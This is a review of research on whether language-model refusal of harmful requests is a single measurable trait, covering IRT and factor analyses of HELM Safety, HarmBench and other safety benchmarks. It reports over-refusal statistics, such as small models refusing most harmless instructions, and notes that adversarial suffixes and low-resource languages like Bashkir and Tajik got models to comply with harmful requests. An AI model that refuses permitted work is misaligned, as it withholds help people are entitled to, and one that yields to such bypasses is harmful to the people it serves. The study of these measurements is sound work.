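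Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, found a similar mixture. They wrote 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. In each set, one prompt called for a refusal because the model could not know the answer, another because the request was unsafe, and the other two were answerable versions. Across six models, the directions for the two kinds of refusal had a peak similarity of 0.70 to 0.79. A classifier trained on internal activity to recognise safety refusals also classified 80% to 86% of the knowledge cases correctly, but one trained on knowledge refusals classified only 58% to 63% of the safety cases correctly, where guessing would give 50%. Son and colleagues suggest that a model first selects refusal as its response and selects the grounds only later, in its final layers. Because they compared unsafe requests with unanswerable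 ones, their results don't show how far refusals about fraud and refusals about weapons share a mechanism.

Recognising harm also seems to be a separate step from refusing. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reports that a model's internal directions for harmfulness and refusal have little in common, and that in one test they had opposite effects on its answers. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found that a multilingual model represented harm in almost the same way in English and several Indian languages, but that the internal change accompanying a refusal was nearly unrelated to that representation. If this is general, a model could have one common way of producing refusals and still show several factors, because it could be good at spotting some harms and poor at spotting others.

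The evidence on whether refusal directions work across languages is mixed. Wang and colleagues, whom Zhang and colleagues cite, had reported that a refusal direction found in one well-trained language works in others. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the work on one open model with three new languages. Belarusian resembled English, but the model complied with 88% of harmful requests in Bashkir and 92% in Tajik, against 5% in English, and the directions found in Bashkir and Tajik had no reliable effect on refusal in any language. The Grok models, by contrast, were stricter in Bengali than in English. Zhang and colleagues say they have no mechanistic explanation for that reversal.

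Models may also differ in how they produce refusals. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) compared four models. Refusal depended on a fairly narrow representation of harm in two of them and on moral content more broadly in another, while the fourth was unclear. The models also differed in how early the decision to refuse formed and whether it could still be reversed. Two models with the same θ could therefore refuse for different reasons, and a single factor could summarise their similar behaviour without reflecting a shared mechanism. The interpretability studies need access to a model's internal activity and mostly use small open models, while Zhang and colleagues tested commercial models through their providers. Testing the shared-mechanism claim directly would require measuring both internal activity and responses in the same models.

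## The view that different kinds of harmful request draw on different traits

On this view, a model that readily reproduces song lyrics may still refuse requests for help with weapons, so a single refusal score averages tendencies that need not vary together. Stewart and colleagues argue for it in their October 2026 audit of the HELM Safety leaderboard, where they concluded that one trait could not account for the leaderboard's refusal scores. A few months earlier, however, Zhang and colleagues had found a single dominant factor across types of harm. The evidence for a separate trait is strong for requests to reproduce copyrighted text and much weaker for other harmful requests.

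### What a test must do to measure an attribute

Stewart and colleagues take their premise from psychology. *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) holds that a test measures an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. A thermometer measures temperature because temperature is real and makes the liquid expand. McCullough (2017) explains in *The Concept of Validity is Much, Much Simpler Than You Think* that either condition can fail. Researchers may be confident that an attribute exists but unsure whether it causes the differences in the results. They may also doubt that the attribute exists, and if it doesn't, no instrument can measure it.

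Stewart and colleagues study an attribute they call harmful refusal, a model's tendency to decline harmful requests. They consider it a strong candidate because developers deliberately train models to have it. If it alone explains the replies, one dimension should account for which models pass which prompts, and models with equal trait estimates should do equally well on every prompt, regardless of who built them. The study tests both predictions.

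Many psychometricians reject this causal premise and treat validity as a property of how someone interprets a score. Stanford AIMS's *Validity*, another chapter of Truong and Koyejo's textbook, adopts the causal definition but recommends judging validity by accumulated evidence, because different causal structures can produce identical replies. Freiesleben (2026) also argues, in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, for defining an attribute by its relations to its measures and to other attributes. A score can be useful without meeting the demanding causal premise. Stewart and colleagues accept that a composite score can rank models by overall safety without measuring any single attribute.

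### Why only HarmBench was usable

Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *HELM Safety*, built the leaderboard from five datasets. One is a multiple-choice test of social bias, which has little to do with refusal. The other four could plausibly measure harmful refusal:

- SimpleSafetyTests has 100 blunt requests that any safe model should refuse.
- AnthropicRedTeam takes its prompts from conversations in which people tried to get harmful replies.
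- XSTest mixes harmful prompts with harmless lookalikes, and Stewart and colleagues consider only the harmful ones.
- HarmBench has direct, contextual and copyright prompts.

On the first three, models passed between 92% and 94% of the time. At a pass rate of 93%, only about six of the study's 81 models fail a typical prompt, so the correlation between two prompts depends on just a few models. On HarmBench, the pass rate was 67%, so about 27 models fail a typical prompt. Stewart and colleagues therefore excluded the other three datasets, but noted that these may still measure refusal well in weaker models.

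Kaiyom and colleagues warned of potential saturation when they launched the leaderboard. A year later, the Future of Life Institute (2025) listed HELM scores for leading models from six developers. Scores on the three saturated datasets (including all of XSTest) ranged from 0.92 to 1.00, while those on HarmBench ranged from 0.40 for Grok-4 to 0.98 for GPT-5.

Stanford AIMS's *HarmBench* page nevertheless labels HarmBench as saturated too, possibly under a different definition. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), for example, defines a benchmark as saturated when it can no longer reliably distinguish among the top-performing models. Such a benchmark can still separate the other models in the pool. Fitting an IRT model depends on variation across the whole pool, and HarmBench has plenty of it.

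### One trait, three traits and seven

Stewart and colleagues dropped six of the leaderboard's 87 models because their data were incomplete. The newest of the remaining 81 are from November 2025. The pool is unlikely to grow because, according to systems-analysis.ru's *HELM Benchmark*, Stanford stopped planning new evaluations for HELM's official leaderboards in June 2026.

The judges were GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. Kaiyom and colleagues chose them partly because other models often declined to grade harmful text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, graded only 73% of one model's HarmBench replies. A reply passes only if both judges give it full marks, so a refusal that one judge marks down slightly counts as a failure, just as full compliance does. This rule removed two of HarmBench's prompts, leaving 398.

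The team randomly split the replies into fitting and held-out sets five times. For each split, they fitted each IRT model from 20 starting points and kept the fit with the highest likelihood on the fitting set. The table gives the average log-loss on the held-out replies. Its last column converts each loss into the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model assigned to the actual outcomes.

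| Fitted model | Traits | Fitted quantities | Held-out log-loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rasch | 1 | 479 | 0.330 | 72% |
| 2PL | 1 | 877 | 0.470 | 63% |
| 3PL (2PL with a floor) | 1 | 1,275 | 0.322 | 72% |
| Exploratory 2PL | 2 to 10 | 1,754 to 8,770 | 0.282 to 0.287 | 75% |
| Rasch: direct, contextual, copyright | 3 | 641 | 0.263 | 77% |
| 2PL: direct, contextual, copyright | 3 | 1,039 | 0.258 | 77% |
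| 2PL: seven harm domains | 7 | 1,363 | 0.255 | 77% |

The three-trait 2PL beat the best one-trait model in all five splits, by between 0.060 and 0.067. Within each split, all 20 fits of the three-trait model beat every one-trait 3PL fit, so the result does not depend on a particular split or starting point. Several eigenvalues after the first also exceeded the threshold for random data, which suggests more than one trait.

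One trait, together with the properties of each prompt, reduces the loss from 0.63 for a constant forecast to 0.322. The two extra traits reduce it by another 0.064, a clear but moderate improvement. Stanford AIMS also fitted a one-trait Rasch model to the same leaderboard data. When one hidden pass and one hidden failure were chosen at random, the model gave the pass the higher probability 92% of the time. Some of that accuracy comes from the model's estimates of prompt difficulty, but one trait is clearly a useful approximation.

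The seven-trait model predicted only slightly better than the three-trait model, and both AIC and BIC favoured three traits. This counts against the idea that each kind of harm has its own trait, because the three-trait model separates only the copyright prompts by kind of harm. Direct and contextual prompts both cover cybercrime, weapons, misinformation and other subjects, but they differ in form. One contextual prompt in *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) supplies a voter's personal profile and asks for an email persuading her that Republicans were stuffing ballot boxes.

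In the seven-trait model, the six domains other than copyright generally correlated with one another at about 0.65 to 0.85, but with copyright at only 0.34 to 0.64. Both the three-trait and the seven-trait models give copyright its own trait, which may explain why they predict almost equally well. A two-trait model, with one trait for copyright and one for everything else, would show how much of the improvement comes from separating copyright, but Stewart and colleagues do not report one.

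### A one-trait model that did not fit

The loss of 0.470 for the one-trait 2PL is suspicious. The 2PL can reproduce any Rasch fit by setting every discrimination to 1, so it should do at least as well as the Rasch model on the replies used for fitting. It might do worse on hidden replies if it overfitted, meaning it learned chance patterns in the fitting data.

The 2PL did worse than the Rasch model because the fitting procedure failed to find good values, not because the 2PL overfitted. Subtracting the complexity penalty from the reported AIC values recovers the log-likelihoods, and dividing by the roughly 25,800 replies used for fitting gives a log-loss of 0.466 for the 2PL and 0.314 for the Rasch model. The 2PL was therefore far worse even on the replies used to fit it.

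Stewart and colleagues used variational inference, which searches for a simple probability distribution over the unknown values instead of maximising the likelihood directly. This method doesn't guarantee that a more general model will fit better, but a gap this large suggests that the fitting failed. The 2PL's loss barely varied across the five splits, so the cause is probably systematic, such as the priors or the search settings, rather than one unlucky start.

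The exploratory models have a milder version of the same problem. An exploratory model with three traits can reproduce anything that the direct, contextual and copyright model can, but by the same calculation its loss on the fitting data is 0.243, compared with 0.225 for that model. The fact that exploratory models don't predict better with more than two traits is therefore weak evidence about how many traits there are.

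A fair comparison sets the three-trait 2PL against the one-trait 3PL, which has a loss of 0.322, or the one-trait Rasch model, at 0.330. Comparing Rasch models with each other avoids the problem of estimating discriminations, and the loss still falls from 0.330 to 0.263. Stewart and colleagues also use the 3PL for their main comparison, so their conclusion holds. But they describe the exploratory models as a sharp improvement on the one-trait 2PL, and most of that improvement comes from how badly the one-trait 2PL was fitted. A properly fitted one-trait 2PL might also do better than 0.322, which would narrow the gap further.

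### Copyright and memory

In the three-trait model, direct and contextual refusal correlate at 0.785, so they share 62% of their variance (the square of the correlation). The copyright trait correlates at 0.603 with contextual refusal. Its correlation with direct refusal is 0.451, so those two traits share only 20% of their variance.

Stewart and colleagues suggest that copyright prompts separate so cleanly because they partly measure memory. A model asked for a chapter of a novel may fail to reproduce it because it refuses or because it doesn't know the text. Suppose two models are equally willing to copy the chapter, but only one memorised it during training. A judge that looks for the actual text will fail that model and pass the other. This breaks Borsboom and colleagues' causal condition, because the difference in results comes from memory and not from refusal. The same problem arises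 when exam questions leak into a model's training data, because a correct answer may then reflect recall instead of ability, as Stanford AIMS points out.

How far this applies to HELM depends on its judges. For copyright prompts, Mazeika and colleagues used a program that compares chunks of the reply with chunks of the original, and counted only actual reproduction. They avoided a language-model judge because it is hard to tell an attempt to copy a text from new writing inspired by it. HELM uses its two language-model judges for all prompts. Those judges might mark a garbled attempt at copying as harmful, which would bring the score closer to measuring willingness, or they might mark it as harmless because the words don't match the original.

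The memory explanation is therefore plausible but untested. Stewart and colleagues did not measure what each model had memorised or rescore the replies with the original program. A separate copyright trait would also appear if, for example, developers had different policies on quoting lyrics and books, or the judges were less consistent on these prompts. Scoring each copyright reply twice, once for whether the model declined and once for whether it reproduced the text, would help distinguish these explanations. If memory is responsible, the scores for declining should correlate with other kinds of refusal much more strongly than the scores for reproducing the text do.

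### What remains without copyright

The team then removed the copyright prompts and compared a one-trait 2PL with a two-trait 2PL that separated direct from contextual requests. This time the one-trait 2PL showed no sign of a failed fit. The two-trait model had a lower held-out log-loss in all five splits, averaging 0.278 against 0.293 for the one-trait model.

Some separation therefore remains, but it is small. The typical probability given to the actual result rises from 74.6% to 75.7%. Direct and contextual prompts make up three quarters of HarmBench, so the same gain would come to about 0.011 across the full benchmark, roughly a sixth of the 0.064 by which three traits beat one. This estimate is rough because removing copyright also changes what the single trait represents, but it suggests that most of the original improvement involves copyright.

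The agreement across the five splits is also weaker evidence than it seems, because all five use the same 81 models. Stewart and colleagues say that the result supports some leftover structure but doesn't establish two distinct attributes. A model might, for instance, do worse on contextual prompts because it fails to connect a long document with the request that follows.

Results from HELM Safety's launch suggest that larger changes in the form of a request matter more. Kaiyom and colleagues retested nine models on HarmBench prompts after adding an unintelligible string that an automated method had generated to make models comply. Without the string, Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.913 and Llama 3 8B scored 0.727. With it, they scored nearly the same, at 0.625 and 0.630. GPT-4 Turbo went from five points ahead of GPT-4o mini to 16 points behind. If a single trait with positive discriminations explained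 the scores, the models would stay in the same order, apart from chance. Nine models and one method of attack are too few to establish a separate trait for resisting jailbreaks, and the current leaderboard can't be used to detect one because its HarmBench requests don't include such attacks.

There may also be a general tendency to refuse alongside the narrower traits. Stanford AIMS explains that two correlated traits can produce the same correlations between items as one general trait plus a specific trait for each group of items. Stewart and colleagues' results are close to what a general trait would produce. If the contextual trait were the general trait, and direct refusal and copyright had loadings of 0.785 and 0.603 on it, those two traits would correlate at 0.785 × 0.603, or 0.47. The reported correlation is 0.451. The study does not rule out a general trait, but this match is not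 evidence for one, because many sets of three correlations would allow a similar account.

This limits what the study can conclude about Borsboom and colleagues' first condition. Stewart and colleagues argue that because several traits drive the replies, nobody can read the HarmBench score as a measure of harmful refusal alone, whatever causes the replies. That conclusion follows, but it doesn't show that harmful refusal does not exist. Finding a single dimension would not have revealed a cause within any one model either. This limit applies to all traits inferred from differences between individuals, and Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden discuss it in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*.

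### Comparing developers at equal strictness

The study's other prediction is that the developer should not matter once models are matched on refusal. Stewart and colleagues tested this by looking for differential item functioning between models from OpenAI (21) and Anthropic (11), the only developers with at least eight models in the pool.

Their main tool, the Mantel–Haenszel test, groups models with similar trait estimates and compares the developers only within each group. The invented example below shows how many models from two developers, X and Y, passed each of two prompts.

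| Band | Prompt 1: X | Prompt 1: Y | Prompt 2: X | Prompt 2: Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laxer models | 6 of 12 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 12 | 1 of 4 |
| Stricter models | 3 of 4 | 6 of 12 | 3 of 4 | 9 of 12 |
| All models | 9 of 16 | 7 of 16 | 6 of 16 | 10 of 16 |

Developer Y's models do much better overall on Prompt 2, but only because more of them are strict. Within each band, the two developers' models pass at the same rate, so the prompt shows no differential functioning. On Prompt 1, X's models do better in both bands, and the bottom row understates the difference because X has more lax models.

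The test combines the bands into one odds ratio:

α = Σ(A × D / N) / Σ(B × C / N).

In each band, A and B are the numbers of X's models that passed and failed, C and D are the same numbers for Y, and N is the total. For Prompt 1, the laxer band adds 6 × 3 / 16 to the numerator and 6 × 1 / 16 to the denominator. The stricter band adds 3 × 6 / 16 and 1 × 6 / 16. The ratio is 2.25 / 0.75, or 3, so X's models have three times the odds of passing as equally strict models from Y. For Prompt 2, the ratio is 1.

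Stewart and colleagues used three bands. Because they tested 398 prompts at once, some would show large ratios by chance. To account for this, they simulated 5,000 response matrices in which developers made no difference and recorded the most extreme result in each. They counted a real prompt as different only if its result was more extreme than 95% of those.

With a single refusal score, 13 prompts passed this threshold. Only one passed when the team matched models separately on direct, contextual and copyright refusal. A second method, which uses the trait estimate itself instead of bands, flagged 17 prompts with the single score and two with the three separate scores. Matching by harm domain left two cybercrime prompts on the main test and four on the second method.

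We would expect the drop from 13 to one if the single score mixed several traits and so matched models badly. A model that is strict about direct requests but lax about copyright can have the same overall estimate as one with the opposite pattern, but the two will differ on many individual prompts. If the team matched models using the one-trait 2PL, their main type of statistical model, its poor fit could also have produced some of the 13.

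But Stewart and colleagues do not conclude that developer differences are absent, because each narrower estimate comes from the same prompts that the test then examines and can hide a real difference. Suppose one developer made its models stricter about every copyright prompt. Under a single score, the test would flag those prompts. With a separate copyright estimate, that developer's models would get higher estimates and the test would compare them with the other developer's strictest models, so the flags would disappear even though the difference in training was real.

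The strict threshold also makes the disappearance look more complete than it is. The team also reports a looser count, which judges each prompt separately and should flag about 20 of the 398 by chance. It flagged 94 prompts when models were matched on one score and 50 when they were matched on three. Prompts are not independent, so the number flagged by chance could vary a good deal, but 50 flagged prompts hardly suggest that the developers' models respond identically once matched.

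The test had little power to detect smaller differences. OpenAI's models passed 87% of the prompts on average and Anthropic's passed 89%, so only about four of the 32 models failed a typical prompt, and the test divided those four among three bands. A comparison of 48 closed models with 33 open ones included more failures. It found no prompts beyond the strict threshold under any scoring scheme, although the closed models passed 78% of prompts and the open ones 51%. As with Prompt 2 in the example, two groups can differ greatly in average strictness even when equally strict models from either group are about equally likely to pass each prompt.

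## The view that refusal strictness is one of several traits in safety benchmarks

Some safety benchmarks consist of harmful requests, while others test whether a model answers harmless questions that sound dangerous, or whether it tells the truth. In August 2026, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues analysed eight benchmarks of these kinds together. They found a trait they call refusal strictness, which covers refusals of both harmful and harmless requests, and evidence of at least one other trait. Refusal strictness closely resembles the reverse of the compliance trait, but it is much less clear what the other traits are.

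### Eight benchmarks and three factors

The team ran the factor analysis on the 134 models, out of 192 tested, that had a valid score on every item. The table shows which factor each benchmark mainly loads on.

| Benchmark | What it tests, according to the team | Judge | Items | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | 296 | Refusal strictness |
| SORRY-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | Fine-tuned language model | 438 | Refusal strictness |
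| AHB | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | 676 | Refusal strictness |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Over-refusal | Language model | 1,318 | Refusal strictness, reversed |
| TruthfulQA | Truthfulness | Text-similarity measure | 817 | Truthfulness |
| Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | Classifier | 802 | Truthfulness |
| AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | Phrase search | 520 | Contextual harm |
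| Health-ORSC | Contextual harm | Phrase search | 200 | Contextual harm |

The Adversarial Humanities Benchmark (AHB) contains harmful requests rewritten in unusual styles. TruthfulQA consists of questions that many people answer with a common falsehood. The number of HarmBench items equals the number of direct and contextual prompts in that benchmark, so the team seems to have left out the copyright prompts. Those prompts account for most of the separation that Stewart and colleagues found within HarmBench.

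The analysis first fits a separate 2PL model to each benchmark, then runs a factor analysis on the eight resulting estimates per model. Because each benchmark has its own scale, estimates from two benchmarks can correlate negatively, which avoids the problem of pooling harmful and harmless prompts in one 2PL. The factor analysis fits the 28 pairwise correlations between benchmarks and allows the factors to correlate.

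One factor explains 47% of the variance in the estimates, two explain 69% and three explain 77%. These shares depend on the choice of benchmarks. Four of the eight benchmarks load mainly on refusal strictness, so it is unsurprising that a single factor explains about half the variance.

The estimates for HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89. Their correlations with OR-Bench-Hard range from −0.67 to −0.77, and are negative because OR-Bench-Hard gives higher scores for answering. Models that refuse harmful requests more often also tend to refuse harmless ones more often, as expected if compliance were a single trait. But this link is weaker, since HarmBench and SORRY-Bench share 79% of their variance with each other and only 45% to 59% with OR-Bench-Hard.

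The strictness factor correlates at 0.65 with the contextual harm factor and at 0.01 with the truthfulness factor. Combining strictness and truthfulness into a single score would therefore lose much more information than combining strictness and contextual harm.

### How many factors the data support

The number of factors supported depends on the measure of fit. The CFI is 0.88 with two factors and 0.97 with three, so only the three-factor model passes the usual threshold of 0.95. One version of parallel analysis keeps three factors and another keeps two. The RMSEA falls from 0.32 with one factor as more are added, but it never reaches the 0.06 that counts as close fit.

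Fonseca Rivera and colleagues attribute the poor RMSEA to the small number of benchmarks, a known weakness of the measure. The three-factor model uses 21 free parameters to reproduce 28 correlations, which leaves only seven degrees of freedom to test it. Having so few makes RMSEA exaggerate the misfit, but it also makes the good CFI weaker evidence that the model fits.

In a second analysis, the team skipped the benchmark-level estimates and fitted exploratory multidimensional IRT models directly to the 134 language models' replies to 5,055 items. They allowed negative discriminations, so the fit did not need a second dimension just to represent harmless prompts. They held out a fifth of the language models at a time. The fourth column converts the likelihood of the held-out rows into the typical probability given to each actual reply.

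| Dimensions | Held-out log-likelihood | Gain | Typical probability | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −281,521 | | 66.0% | 582,104 |
| 2 | −266,803 | 14,718 | 67.4% | 570,869 |
| 3 | −260,009 | 6,794 | 68.1% | 573,025 |
| 4 | −257,724 | 2,286 | 68.4% | 582,976 |

The gains look enormous because they add up over about 677,000 replies. Per reply they are modest, and they shrink quickly after the second dimension. (Stewart and colleagues' results give higher typical probabilities, but they held out single replies instead of whole models.)

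Two dimensions give the best BIC when n is the number of models, but one would if n were the number of replies. The held-out likelihood does not depend on n, and it is clearly higher with more than one dimension.

When the fit has only one dimension, that dimension is refusal strictness. HarmBench's items load on it at 0.92 on average, SORRY-Bench's at 0.90 and OR-Bench-Hard's at −0.64. Strictness is therefore the main way these models differ, and further dimensions describe the remaining differences. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues conclude that at least two traits are robust, but say they cannot cleanly decide between two and three.

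### Doubts about the other two factors

The factor names are interpretations of which benchmarks load together. In a post about the paper, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say they "eyeballed" the names and that the names need more validation.

"Contextual harm" is a doubtful name for what AdvBench and Health-ORSC have in common. AdvBench is a list of direct harmful instructions. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) built Health-ORSC, described in *Health-ORSC-Bench*, to measure over-refusal in medicine. They had a language model rewrite 2,306 harmful health-related prompts as harmless requests that still look risky, and kept the 31,920 rewrites that at least four of seven moderation models judged harmless. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used 200 Health-ORSC items but do not say whether these were harmful originals or harmless rewrites. Scores on these items correlate positively with refusals on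 AdvBench, so refusing probably raised the score. If the items were harmless rewrites, a higher score would then mean more over-refusal.

Two benchmarks are also too few to define a factor reliably. The estimates for AdvBench and Health-ORSC correlate at 0.58. If one factor explains all of that correlation, the two loadings must multiply to 0.58, but they could be 0.76 and 0.76, or 0.64 and 0.90. Only correlations with the other six benchmarks can narrow the possibilities, and the factor would probably disappear if AdvBench or Health-ORSC were removed. The truthfulness factor has the same weakness because it is based on a correlation of 0.52 between TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer.

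Scores on AdvBench and Health-ORSC may correlate because the team graded these two benchmarks, and no others in the suite, with a phrase search. This method counts an unusually worded refusal as compliance, and an apology followed by help as refusal. A model's phrasing habits would therefore move both scores in the same direction and could create a factor. The collection also includes Llama Guard 4, which labels messages as safe or unsafe instead of answering them. A phrase search would find no refusal in its output, but a language-model judge would find no help with anything harmful.

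The other factors also correspond to the type of judge. Language models grade all four benchmarks on the strictness factor, while a classifier and a similarity measure grade the two on the truthfulness factor. The choice of judge is unlikely to explain differences as large as those behind the strictness factor, but it could more easily produce a third factor that adds only eight percentage points to the variance explained.

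Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) found in *OR-Bench* that AdvBench ranked models almost exactly as their own harmful prompts did, with a rank correlation of 0.991. This makes AdvBench's separation from HarmBench and SORRY-Bench here more surprising. If AdvBench normally behaves like other tests of harmful refusal, something else must explain the separation, and the judge is an obvious candidate.

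But when Cui and colleagues compared a phrase search with GPT-4 as judge, the results differed by only 2.4% for a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1.2% for Llama 3 70B. The gap may be larger for newer models, which increasingly avoid outright refusals, according to Zhang, Huang and colleagues. If the third factor remained after a language-model judge regraded the AdvBench and Health-ORSC replies, phrase searching could not be the cause.

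Shared content is a weaker explanation. Zhang, Huang and colleagues took some of their original harmful prompts from AdvBench, but they count only 88 health-related prompts in it, compared with 1,800 in a medical benchmark they also used. They drew on HarmBench and Do-Not-Answer too, and neither loads mainly on the third factor.

Do-Not-Answer does not load with the other tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests, although it should if its scores measure refusal. Its scoring may explain this. The classifier passes any reply that is not harmful, so a model can pass by correcting a false premise or giving careful advice, and the same habits should help on TruthfulQA. Both benchmarks might also reward general ability, since a knowledgeable model can avoid a falsehood or a harmful mistake without being especially committed to the truth. A suite without tests of ability cannot separate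 these possibilities.

The grouping also hides a strong link between AHB and TruthfulQA. Models that resist harmful requests in unusual styles, as measured by AHB, tend to do worse on TruthfulQA, and the two benchmarks' estimates correlate at −0.56. The strictness and truthfulness factors are almost uncorrelated, so the benchmarks would be too if AHB depended only on strictness and TruthfulQA only on truthfulness. At least one of them must therefore have a sizeable loading on another factor.

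### Safety and general reasoning

Analyzing safety benchmarks alongside tests of ability can show which of them partly measure ability. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) applied multidimensional IRT to 100 open-weight models and more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. Six benchmarks test general reasoning and ten come from a safety suite. Ai2 fitted the IRT model without labeling the benchmarks by group, and the two main dimensions still matched this division. Both dimensions reappeared each time Ai2 repeated the analysis.

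The fitted model predicted 79% of held-out results correctly. A simpler method, which used only each model's average score on the benchmark, predicted 70% correctly. Using two dimensions and the properties of each question therefore predicts individual replies considerably better than using the average score alone.

HarmBench's direct and contextual prompts both aligned with the safety dimension, while its copyright prompts aligned more with general reasoning. This result, from a different pool of models, supports Stewart and colleagues' finding that the copyright prompts differ from the others. Other safety benchmarks mostly measured ability. Scores on BBQ, a test of social bias, correlated at 0.85 with the reasoning dimension and at only −0.06 with the safety dimension.

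WildJailbreak, another benchmark in the suite, has 2,000 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones. Scores on the harmful prompts aligned with the safety dimension, while scores on the harmless prompts aligned more closely with general reasoning. XSTest, which also mixes harmful and harmless prompts, correlated about equally with both dimensions. If a single compliance trait determined all these replies, scores on the harmless prompts should have correlated negatively with the safety dimension, as OR-Bench-Hard scores do with refusal strictness.

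The two studies conflict less than they seem to. A model's response to a harmless prompt can depend on both dimensions, because the model must understand the prompt and be willing to answer it. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues included no reasoning benchmarks, so their analysis had no clear reasoning dimension for OR-Bench-Hard to align with. In Ai2's analysis, the 250 harmless prompts made up less than 1% of the questions and had little influence on the dimensions. Ai2 warns that a different mix of benchmarks could produce different dimensions. The models it analyzed all date from March 2025 or earlier, whereas Fonseca Rivera and colleagues included many newer ones.

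### Does answering harmless requests belong to the same trait?

Before anyone applied IRT to refusal, Cui and colleagues found that models that refuse more harmful prompts also tend to refuse more harmless ones. Across 32 models from eight families, the rank correlation between the two refusal rates was 0.89. When they added an instruction to be both helpful and safe, GPT-3.5 Turbo refused about 35 percentage points more of the harmful prompts and 55 points more of the harmless ones. For Mistral Large, the increases were about 20 and 10 points. Both kinds of refusal rose in both models, as expected if they reflect a shared trait, but the ratio of the two increases differed greatly between the models.

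The way Cui and colleagues selected the prompts may exaggerate the link. They had a language model turn harmful prompts into harmless ones, then kept the 80,000 that three other models voted safe. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used the hard subset, OR-Bench-Hard, which contains about 1,300 prompts that several leading models refused. To illustrate the voting models' accuracy, Cui and colleagues give a calculation in which 1.8% of the accepted prompts are harmful. At that rate, the full collection would contain 1,440 harmful prompts, more than the total number in the hard subset. The true number is probably lower, but models are especially likely to refuse harmful prompts, so some may well have ended up in the hard subset. OR-Bench-Hard would then partly measure the refusal of harmful requests, which would strengthen its correlation with HarmBench.

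The link disappeared across models in a test with plainly harmless requests. Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, gave 72 models 270 harmful instructions for a simulated hospital robot, such as ignoring an emergency alarm, and 270 harmless counterparts. The rank correlation between how often a model broke medical ethics on the harmful instructions and how often it refused the harmless ones was −0.099, not significantly different from zero. The correlation was strong within single families, at −0.893 for seven Claude models and −0.821 for seven Gemini models, so the stricter models in each family also refused more harmless instructions.

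Part of the reason is that most models rarely refused such obviously harmless instructions. The over-refusal rate was below 10% for 44 of the 72 models, which leaves little variation to correlate with other measures. This is compatible with a single compliance trait, because such prompts would separate only the strictest models from the rest.

It explains some individual models less well. Llama 3.2 3B refused 57% of the harmless instructions, yet every Llama model in the study violated medical ethics on more than 60% of the harmful ones. A reminder to behave responsibly raised MedGemma 4B's refusals of harmless instructions from 7% to 96%, but every model that received the reminder violated medical ethics on at least 71.9% of the harmful instructions. Violating medical ethics is not quite the same as complying, but these small models seem to have refused without distinguishing harmful instructions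 from harmless ones.

A second trait, the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, can reconcile the strong and weak correlations. Suppose a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests is s + d and its tendency to refuse harmless ones is s − d, where s is strictness and d is this ability. If s and d vary independently across models, with variances S and D, the two tendencies correlate at

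r = (S − D) / (S + D).

If models differ only in strictness, D is zero and the correlation is 1. The correlation falls to 0.72 when D is about a sixth of S, and to 0.10 when D is about four fifths of S. The first value is the middle of the range that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found (with the sign reversed), and the second is close to Nakao and Takemoto's result for all 72 models. Models from one developer probably differ less in d than models in a pool that includes both tiny open models and the largest commercial ones, which would explain the strong trade-offs within the Claude and Gemini families. Ai2's result also fits if d depends partly on general reasoning.

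Even these two traits don't fully describe over-refusal. Zhang, Huang and colleagues tested 30 models on 1,000 of their harmless prompts that at least ten of the models had refused. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 74% of the prompts related to biological and chemical harm and 23% of those related to mental abuse. Gemini 3 Pro refused 21% and 62% respectively. If a single trait determined how often models refuse harmless requests, the same model should have been stricter on both subjects, unless the two groups of prompts differed greatly in discrimination or difficulty. A phrase search also scored these replies, but a model's phrasing habits would tend to raise or lower both of its rates together, so they can't easily explain the reversal. The two companies seem to have set different refusal thresholds for different subjects.

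## The view that compliance has a right amount

On this view, a model can be too compliant for one request and not compliant enough for another, so more compliance is not always better or always worse. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) argues this for propensities in general, meaning systematic tendencies in a model's behaviour. It replaces the steadily rising curve of ordinary IRT with one that rises and then falls. The paper did not test refusals of harmful requests. Its curve makes the same predictions as the ordinary one for prompts that a model should simply answer or simply refuse, but different predictions for requests that a model should answer only in part.

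### Capabilities and propensities

A rising curve suits capabilities because extra skill at arithmetic never makes a sum harder, but risk aversion can be too high or too low. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give the example of a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The right answer is the 50% chance, which is worth the most on average, at $15. A very cautious agent will take the $10 and a reckless one will gamble on the $500, so both get the question wrong.

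*Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026), which shares an author with the first paper, treats capabilities and propensities as two kinds of disposition. A disposition is a fact about what something would do in given circumstances. A glass, for example, is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. A capability shows in how behaviour changes with the demands of a task, such as the number of digits in a sum, and a propensity shows in how behaviour changes with incentives. One of the paper's examples of a propensity is whether a model gives forbidden instructions when the user offers a moral justification, seems desperate, or gives no sign that anyone is monitoring the conversation.

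They suggest that many propensities will not follow a steadily rising curve, since too much honesty can be as unsafe as too little. But their definition does not require a peak. For example, the chance that a model gives forbidden instructions could rise steadily with its compliance, and a peak would appear only if the researcher scored whether the reply was right.

### The two-sided curve

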